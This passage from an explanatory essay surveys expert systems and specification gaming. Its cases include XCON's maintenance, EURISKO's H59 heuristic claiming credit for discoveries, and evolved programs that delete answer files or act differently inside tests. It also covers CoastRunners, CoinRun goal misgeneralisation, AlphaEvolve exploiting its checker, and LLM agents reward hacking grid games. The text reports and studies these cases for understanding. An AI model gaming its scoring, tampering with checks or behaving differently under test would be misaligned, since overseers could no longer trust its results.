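From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, when people at DEC had expected the program to get at least 90% right. The reports divided fairly evenly between wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, input mistakes, and confusion on the part of the person reporting, where there was no fault. So about two in five concerned the rules. McDermott attributed the problems to the program having met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. He and the six experts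 had been able to inspect everything in the program, but they had not learned from this how it would do on the rest.

That year a factory manager complained that XCON added the missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building it. But about a fifth of orders were incomplete, and for these the factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. XCON's diagrams included parts that nobody had ordered, so the factory couldn't use them for assembly. The rules worked as McDermott had intended, but what he intended didn't suit the people who used the program. He and two colleagues solved the problem in less than a month's work by having XCON configure such orders a second time, without the parts that depended on missing ones.

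XCON became a great success. Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put its accuracy at 95–98% over the 80,000 orders it had processed by 1986, and its savings at $25 million a year. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, add that its configurations were more uniform than those of the human editors, an unexpected benefit that let DEC tune its factory to more standardised orders.

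The program also kept growing. It had about 2,500 rules by 1984 and about 3,500 by 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. They considered its performance satisfactory but reported that it was becoming harder to change.

DEC kept offering new components, and XCON needed information about them, so the high rate of change doesn't measure how often XCON was wrong. Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 rules that DEC's engineers had added by 1986. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the task to matters such as laying out cables. The other half refined XCON's existing knowledge, and most of these refinements were major.

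### Why XCON became hard to change

XCON's rules had no certainty factors, so the problem with the urns did not arise. But the exception for deductive rules did not cover most of them. A rule about parallel lines states a fact that stays true, whereas most of XCON's rules were instructions to do something, and each action could affect which rules applied next.

Suppose two engineers add to the earlier rule that puts a board in a free slot. One adds a rule that if a board that connects terminals has no place and there is a free slot, the system should first reserve space for the board's sockets on the back panel. The other adds a rule that if an extra-long board has no place and there is a free slot, the system should put it in the end slot. Each rule is sensible, but both match when an order includes an extra-long board that connects terminals. If the interpreter happens to apply the rule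 for long boards first, the board has a place, so the rule for terminal boards no longer matches and nothing reserves the panel space. To understand the error, an engineer needs to know both rules and how the interpreter chose between them.

XCON's interpreter had several methods of choosing between matching rules. McDermott relied most on one that preferred a rule that matched everything another rule matched and more, on the assumption that someone had written it for that special case. This let engineers add exceptions without editing the general rule, but a new rule could also stop an old one from applying, with no sign of this in the old rule's text. McDermott noted that it often made no difference which matching rule went first, so two matching rules would not always have produced a clash like the one above. But with thousands of rules, an engineer could hardly check every pair.

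Piecemeal growth also made the rules harder to follow. McDermott thought it was the only practical way to build such a program, because experts often remembered what they knew only when they saw the program make a mistake. He also thought it was likely to leave a convoluted set of rules. When he and three colleagues rewrote XCON in 1980, they cut it from 750 rules to about 500 while adding some new abilities. They removed about 150 rules because they were redundant or because a general rule or a simpler strategy could replace them. McDermott was surprised by how much smaller the program became, and he predicted it would need rewriting again.

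DEC developed a new rule language called RIME and began writing XCON's successor in it. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, describe the maintenance of XCON as "such a nightmare" that DEC decided it needed the new language. They explain that one of the main difficulties with large rule-based systems was that engineers usually had not specified what each rule was for. An engineer could read a rule's conditions and action and still not know why it was there, or what might go wrong without it.

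DEC undertook the expensive rewrite to make the program easy to change again, which had been one of the main attractions of using rules. According to Middlesex University's notes, the purpose was to restore the system's operation, but that seems too strong, since Soloway and colleagues found the old version's performance satisfactory.

### Whether these were only maintenance problems

Someone who thinks authorship gives control can reply that all large programs are hard to maintain. XCON's engineers could read any rule, and when the program made a mistake, they could find the rule responsible and change it. Bobrow and colleagues took roughly this view. They called the cost of maintaining XCON "still high", but thought the savings made it very worthwhile.

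The reply is largely right about correcting faults. DEC sorted problem reports by cause and gave each kind to someone whose job was to fix it. After each change to MYCIN, its builders could rerun a library of old cases overnight and see which recommendations were different. They also counted how often each rule applied. Some never did, occasionally because of a typing error in their conditions, and others applied in cases where they shouldn't have. A doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could ask for the rules behind it. Nobody can trace a chatbot's mistake to a weight and read what that weight means, as they could with a rule.

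But the reply leaves out prediction. MYCIN's builders needed the overnight runs because they could not reliably tell from reading a new rule how it would change the results on old cases. People could correct XCON's mistakes only after experts or factory staff found them by checking its diagrams. This worked well for computer orders because people could check a diagram before building the machine, and a mistake they missed usually meant a delay while the factory waited for a part. It would have worked less well if the first mistake had done serious harm, or if nobody had been able to recognise a mistake.

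The reply also credits authorship with control that came from other sources. The DEC employees who took over XCON had not written the original program, and most of them knew little about AI. Polit, a DEC employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that they needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. They gained control over the program by learning to read its rules and acting on reports of its mistakes.

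Engineers lost control over XCON even though people had written all of its rules, both the 250 it had in 1979 and the 6,200 it had in 1987. By 1987, engineers were less able to tell what each rule was for and what else would happen if they changed it.

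## Evolved programs that passed the test in unintended ways

People who use *evolutionary computation* write a process of variation and selection, modelled loosely on biology, and a computer runs it until it produces a good enough design. Unlike XCON's engineers, they write no part of the finished design themselves.

Suppose engineers want a simulated four-legged robot to walk. They decide that a list of 50 numbers will set the timing and strength of its leg movements, and the computer fills in 100 such lists at random. A simulator tries each list for ten seconds, and a *fitness function* scores it, perhaps by how far the robot went. Most of the robots barely move. The computer throws away the worst 80 lists, copies the other 20 until it has 100 again, and changes a few numbers in each copy at random. It repeats this for hundreds of generations. If a random change helps a robot go further,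 the list with that change gets more copies, and later changes build on it.

The engineers in this example wrote the training procedure, which consists of the ways a design could vary, the simulated world, and the fitness function, which scores each design and serves as the objective. Unlike gradient descent, this method needs only a score for each candidate, so engineers can use it on designs that have no slopes to calculate, such as the text of a program. They also don't need to know what a good design looks like, which is much of the appeal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the method to horse breeding, in which a breeder can mate the two fastest horses but can't design the foal.

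### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, applied variation and selection to rules themselves. *EURISKO* (1983) describes his program of the same name, which looked for new ideas in fields from set theory to chip design. It used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. One was to try generalizing any operation that had succeeded many times. EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same kind of record as any other concept, with labelled entries for things like its conditions, actions and creator. The program could therefore use heuristics to inspect and rewrite other heuristics as easily as ideas about numbers.

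Each record included a *Worth*, a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful the thing it described had been. For example, Lenat gave EURISKO a record for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because a ship could carry enough armour to make such guns harmless. Heuristics also had a Worth, and other things being equal, the program chose those with a higher Worth.

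The process sometimes worked as Lenat hoped. After EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times, another heuristic led the program to generalise it by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version passed a preliminary test of relevance much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, did well enough to stay permanently.

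H59 was one of the first heuristics that Lenat's program EURISKO created, and its Worth, a score meant to measure how useful a heuristic had been, soon reached 999. Lenat was excited, but when he examined H59 he couldn't see what it was doing so well. He monitored it more closely and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO relied on those records to assign Worth, so H59 got credit for conjectures it hadn't helped find.

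In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article based on interviews with Lenat, Johnson (1984) wrote that the heuristic had in effect learned how to cheat. It did not need to intend this, because if a program promotes rules according to the discoveries listed under their names, any rule that adds its name to good discoveries will be promoted, however it arose.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard he wrote. Deleting H59 would have removed only one rule, and another like it could have appeared the next night. He finally settled on a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system couldn't modify, which dealt with all rules of this kind.

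Lenat had less to do with removing another troublesome heuristic, under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. EURISKO happened to pick that heuristic as one of the first to delete.

### The Traveller tournaments

Lenat's best-known result came from Traveller, a science-fiction game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to about 100 warships and then fought the other players' fleets. The rules filled more than 100 pages and each ship involved about 50 choices, so nobody could try every fleet. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game to EURISKO by hand and gave it a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program varied the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

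Lenat entered the resulting fleet in a tournament in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. Most of his opponents had about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. He had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced the enemy fleet from 20 ships to 15 and Lenat's from 96 to 81. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and Lenat had 46.

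Some features of the fleet made sense only under the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that ordinary weapons couldn't hit it. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if his own fleet started losing, the rules let him leave only this ship at the front, repair all the others behind it and begin the battle again, as often as he liked, and the opponent surrendered after a few calculations.

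Lenat called these discoveries loopholes and didn't mind them, because his goal was to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare. He got what he intended, but the game's designers did not. They had written all the rules and studied a detailed mathematical model of the game by computer, yet they wrongly concluded that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships. They changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things, and Lenat won again with very fast ships that had no armour. He told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

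Traveller players and historians of computing have since examined this story, and most of it holds up. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among players some 35 years later, Pete worked from a published listing of the 1981 fleet and thought it met the rules as written, though another player complained that it abused the rules on detachable fuel tanks. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft from Lenat's files, confirms that "Rocks" had won contrary to many expectations. Rocks were ships of the kind Lenat used, which the rules let players build cheaply from hollowed-out asteroids.

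Lenat wrote that his win made him the top-ranked player in the United States, but *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, lists three such tournaments in 1981 with three different winners and no play-off. The online commenter jonoff noticed that a 2009 magazine article quoted Lenat as saying his ships had "absolutely no defense", whereas Johnson had described heavy armour. The fleet listing and Lenat's 1983 paper match Johnson's description, so Lenat probably misremembered.

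It is harder to tell how much of the winning fleet was EURISKO's work. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. Every morning he went through its results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, though he said the program came up with all the innovative designs. His paper also reports that the runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet, which is some reason to think a person could have found the main idea unaided.

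Outsiders couldn't check any of this while Lenat was alive, because he kept the code private. After he died, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code had turned up in a Stanford archive, and another enthusiast soon had EURISKO running with almost no changes. According to *Eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, the people restoring it had promised to release the Traveller part later. The H59 story also depends on Lenat's word. But the doubts about how much EURISKO contributed don't affect the lesson about the game's designers, because their rules had those loopholes whoever found them.

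### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. In the most common kind, the evolved design scored well, but the score didn't measure what the researcher wanted. Researchers now call this *specification gaming*.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to move across the ground with limbs or by wriggling like snakes, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Some evolved into tall, rigid creatures that fell over, in some cases turning somersaults on the way down. Falling turns height into speed, and a tall, rigid body is much simpler to evolve than working legs. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to topple before the scoring began.

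Fixing a flawed test once isn't always enough. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, which a motionless tower couldn't raise. Some of the new creatures did nearly ten times better than before, and anyone reading only the scores would have thought the new fitness function was a great success. When Krcah watched them, he saw a creature with a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first, and swung its foot high into the air without jumping.

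GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, evolves changes to the faulty code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so it passed. When other researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none.

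In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with the right answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though all of them were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran. With no answers to compare against, the scoring code gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others. Like H59, the candidate had gained by changing what the score was calculated from. The researchers used a similar fix, rewriting the scoring or blocking certain actions, and GenProg eventually produced working repairs.

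Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. He wanted to stop them from getting any faster at copying so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise, because organisms were passing the test by behaving differently inside it.

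Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs, so they appeared harmless in the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He switched to random inputs like those in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs, but copying speeds still rose. The organisms could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, and could benefit from it afterwards. Ofria finally tracked copying speeds in the main environment along each line of descent, and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

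Selection explains this result without any deceit by the organisms, which were only a few dozen instructions long. A test that eliminates fast copiers leaves behind the slow ones and any fast ones that pass, and the fast ones then multiply more quickly. By applying a flawed test more rigorously, Ofria selected more strongly for fast copiers that could pass it. His last version worked because it measured copying speed in the environment where he cared about it.

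In other cases, the designers left out a requirement so obvious to experts that nobody thought to write it down. One evolved set of lenses met every formal requirement and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Selection can favour features that the score ignores, even when the score has no loopholes. Evolved programs, for example, often fill up with instructions that do nothing. Imagine two programs with equal scores, one with ten working instructions and the other with the same ten plus 90 idle ones. A random change to one instruction always hits a working part of the short program, but does so only one time in ten in the long program. The long program's offspring therefore keep their parent's score more often. Long programs take over because of how the designers set up mutation, even though the score gives no credit for length. Researchers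 found that this growth made their runs extremely slow. It also slowed further improvement, since most mutations no longer had any effect.

### Flaws in the simulated world

Robert Feldt wanted to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Each aircraft hooked onto a cable, and the software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score rewarded a smooth stop, with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take a long time, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

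The solutions applied enormous force. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. It therefore recorded a huge force as zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score. The fitness function was mostly sound, since low stress is desirable, but the simulator didn't match the real world when the numbers got large.

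This problem differs from that of Sims's falling creatures, which obeyed the physics he had intended. Sims could have found the flaw by looking at his score and thinking about tall objects, but studying Feldt's score would not have revealed the problem. Feldt caught it because he suspected that the answers had come too easily. The experience later led to work on deliberately using evolution to find faults in software.

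Sims also found flaws in his simulator. Some of the swimming creatures he evolved twitched small body parts very fast, which made errors build up in the simulator's arithmetic and pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. After he corrected the flaws, the creatures evolved many physically realistic ways of moving.

Sometimes people disagree about whose mistake it was. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his algorithm scored each arrangement using their model of the forces between atoms. It put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different law, and they then ended the collaboration.

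### Good solutions that nobody expected

Other unexpected results did not need fixing. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation that it could switch to. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the process found a gait in which it turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

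Cully's team had predicted the result wrongly, but it served their purpose, because they wanted as many ways of walking as they could find and this was one they hadn't thought possible. AlphaGo's 37th move was also a surprise that served its designers' purpose.

An unexpected solution can count as a success or a failure depending on where people plan to use it. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, which it was on that trail, but an organism that always stops after the same number of steps would presumably stop too early on a longer one.

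The engineer Adrian Thompson ran into this difficulty with a physical chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. He evolved the connections to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly. As Lehman and colleagues recount, it worked only at the temperatures found in his laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Thompson also disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit then performed worse. Those parts had apparently been influencing the rest through subtle electromagnetic coupling.

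Thompson tested every candidate on real hardware, so a flawed simulator can't explain the result. His score also accurately measured how well each circuit separated the two signals on that chip in that room. But many circuits could have separated them there, and the score did not favor those that would also work on another chip or on a hot day. This is another case of underdetermination, and here the outcome depended on properties of the chip that no engineer had written down or even measured. The result would have delighted someone who only wanted to see what evolution could do with a chip, but a manufacturer would have had to think beforehand of testing every candidate on several chips and at several temperatures.

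### Language models as the source of variation

Random changes to a program usually break it, which long limited what people could evolve. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose the changes instead. The model was trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, so its changes are far more likely to work. Users still write the scoring code, and the system still selects programs by their scores.

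The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with three colleagues, wrote in November 2025 that it was extremely good at finding exploits in the code that checked its answers. In one problem they wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Their checker treated two distances as equal if they matched to a high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, where the differences between distances were too small for the checker to detect. Punch's carbon atoms had ended up on top of one another in much the same way, though the process that put them there had no knowledge of mathematics. Tao recommended exact arithmetic and cautious scoring wherever a measurement is uncertain, and reported that making a checker hard to exploit took real human effort.

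Tao and his colleagues reported on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on it for several. Although the researchers didn't foresee what AlphaEvolve would produce, they could get these results because they could check each output and tighten the checker when one passed in an unintended way.

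### Ninety stories and no rate

We can't tell from these examples how often evolved designs go wrong, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises. They sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for people in the field, received 90, and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. A researcher whose robot walked as expected would have had nothing to submit.

Calculating a rate from the 90 stories would require knowing how many experiments they came from. If the people on those lists had run 1,000 experiments between them, the stories would cover 9%. If they had run 100,000, the figure would be less than 0.1%. Nobody counted the experiments, and not everyone with a story would have sent it in. Lehman and colleagues do say that the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This compares kinds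 of surprise and doesn't measure how many runs produce one.

Published papers are no better as a sample, because they underreport surprises. Researchers usually fix the loophole, run the experiment again and report only the final version, and Lehman and colleagues suspect that reviewers penalize those who report more. Someone who read only the journals would think that these methods nearly always work the first time. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often results surprise them, which would at least include people who have had no surprises.

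The anecdotes show that people who write the score, the simulator and the ways of varying a design do not always get the behaviour they intended. Sims's creatures, for example, did not walk at the first attempt. One well-documented exception is enough to establish this, however it came to light. But someone deciding whether to trust an evolved design needs to know how often such exceptions occur, and a collection of the field's best stories is little help in estimating that, because the stories were chosen for being striking.

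## Game-playing agents and the rewards they were given

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward and let the computer find behaviour that earns it, much as evolutionary computation finds designs that score well. The learning system is called an *agent*, and its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*. Video games are a good place to see what can go wrong, because the reward is usually simple and anyone can watch what the agent does to get it.

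Two famous failures look alike on video but have different causes. In one, a boat never finishes its race because its designers chose the wrong reward. In the other, a character runs straight past the coin it should collect. Its reward was right, but its training levels were too similar.

### The boat that didn't finish

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the company included the game in a set of tests for learning methods and used the score as the reward, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

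The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally. This is specification gaming, as it was when Sims rewarded creatures for speed and they fell over.

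The game's makers, not OpenAI, wrote the scoring rule, and they wrote it for people, who already know what a race is. A person who found the lagoon might circle there for a while but would be unlikely to think this was winning. The score worked as a proxy for human players because they had another reason to finish the race, which the agent, trained only on the score, lacked.

A loop can easily be worth more than a finish line. Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* later rewards, multiplying each one by a number γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every step the agent has to wait. Suppose γ is 0.95 and an agent can earn 1 point a step for ever by circling. Its total is

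1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

If finishing gives a single reward of 10 and ends the game, circling forever is worth twice as much, even to an agent that could finish on its next step. The total reward from circling exceeds 10 after fourteen steps. Circling for n steps and then finishing is worth 20 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ, which rises with n, so the best policy is never to finish.

A designer who notices the loop can change the numbers, though this takes some care. Lowering γ to 0.8 cuts the loop's value to 5, but it also cuts the value of a finish line ten steps away to about 1. With γ at 0.95, a prize 100 steps away would have to be about 3,400 to match the loop's value, if the agent earned nothing on the way.

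OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, most of whom head for the finish, or having people judge the agent's games. It thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. It also proposed inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent might learn from ordinary racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and then apply that lesson where leaving the road is a serious mistake.

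### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

An agent that gets a reward only for finishing may wander for a very long time before it first finishes. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. These bonuses can also lead an agent into a loop. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

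In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a research paper of the same name, gives a simpler example in which a bicycle moves along a row of four places with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, so a move right now earns 2 points while a move left still loses 1. Going right and then left again earns a total of 1 point. If later rewards aren't discounted, the bicycle can always score more by going back and forth once more before it heads for the goal.

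The paper behind the lecture gives a way to prevent this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state of the game a number Φ (phi), called its *potential*, which might stand for how promising the state looks. The bonus for a move is then

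γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Klassen gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting, γ is 1, so a move right adds 3 and a move left now subtracts 3. If the bicycle goes right and then left, it loses 2 points, the same as it did with no bonus.

The same thing happens on every route, because almost all of the bonuses cancel. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses add up to

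[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Mathematicians call this *telescoping*, after the way a telescope's tubes slide into each other. After T steps, only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first of these terms shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In a game that ends, the designer can get the same result by giving every final state a potential of zero, since the leftover term could otherwise make one ending look better than another.

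*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can earn bonuses by going round a loop, though people sometimes say it can't. Suppose every state has a potential of −10 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Each step then earns a bonus of 0.5, and an agent that circles forever collects discounted bonuses that add up to 10. The agent gains nothing by circling, because the total is the same under any other policy.

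Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the game. Designers who use potentials therefore know before training that a bad choice of Φ may slow the learning down but can't make circling the best policy if it wasn't already. Ideally, Φ would be the total reward that a perfect player could expect from each state. Nobody who needs to train an agent knows that total, but a rough guess, such as the negative of the distance to the goal, can help.

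The guarantee is about which policy is best, and a real training run may stop well short of it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee.

More importantly for control, the theorem's guarantee applies to the objective as the designers wrote it, regardless of what they meant. For example, the boat can earn 20 by circling or 10 by finishing at once. Adding a potential-based bonus for progress along the course, with a potential of 5 at the start, lowers both totals by 5, to 15 and 5, so the boat still does better by circling.

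DeepMind (2020) presents CoastRunners as a case of bad shaping, in which points for hitting targets changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. That would be right if the agent had also received a reward for finishing that was enough by itself to make racing the best policy. But OpenAI describes the targets as the way players score, not as a bonus on top of a reward for racing. If so, there was no correct objective for the theorem to preserve, and someone would first have had to write one that made finishing worthwhile.

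### The coin that was always on the right

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, and it is hard to think of a better reward for training an agent to collect coins. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

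This is goal misgeneralisation. On the training levels, going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward, so the reward alone could not determine which one the agent learned, just as one training case could not determine both weights in the two-weight model. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn, but nobody had a formula for predicting which one the agent would learn.

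The success rate alone can make this failure look like moderate skill at getting coins. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment, with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of play, in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But an agent heading right will run into some coins by accident, and a baseline agent got 55.50%. The trained agent ran past coins that weren't in its way, and its small advantage over the baseline may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

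Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

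Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied a CoinRun agent that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. They found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, an agent that asks for help only when its internal state looks unusual may not ask when the coin moves.

Designers who knew about the problem could correct it by changing the training levels, without changing the reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did far better on the test levels, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere.

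But such a small change does not always work. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Letting the cheese appear in a small region near the corner during training helped only a little. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

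Designers also have to think of the right thing to vary. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape. In a third game, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys they already had.

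The two kinds of failure call for different checks. The CoastRunners agent scored very well while doing the wrong thing, so its score would never have revealed the problem, and somebody had to watch it play. The CoinRun agent's score fell as soon as the coin moved, so the score could reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to test the agent with the coin in a different place.

### Boat races for language models

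Language model agents already know a good deal about races and coins, so we might expect them to see what a designer meant. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this by turning a set of simple grid games into text. *Reward hacking* is another name for specification gaming, though people often use it more loosely for any cheating on a task. In one game, Boat Race, an agent earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit, and the designers want it to complete laps. Each game also has a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designers want. The prompts included the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the goal.

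OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow tile, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behaviour an exploit, but it earned less than completing laps even under the reward as written. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 in visible reward, against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini exploited the visible reward more clearly in a game with a short path through a hazardous area, where it averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and only 13.39 on the hidden score.

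Telling the agent what the designers wanted helped. Another version of the Qwen model raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9.06 to 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48.42 without being told. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models further on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled into it before trying the safer ones.

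An agent could also earn a good hidden score for the wrong reason. One game tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it never resisted being shut down. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for something to collect and walked into it on purpose.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

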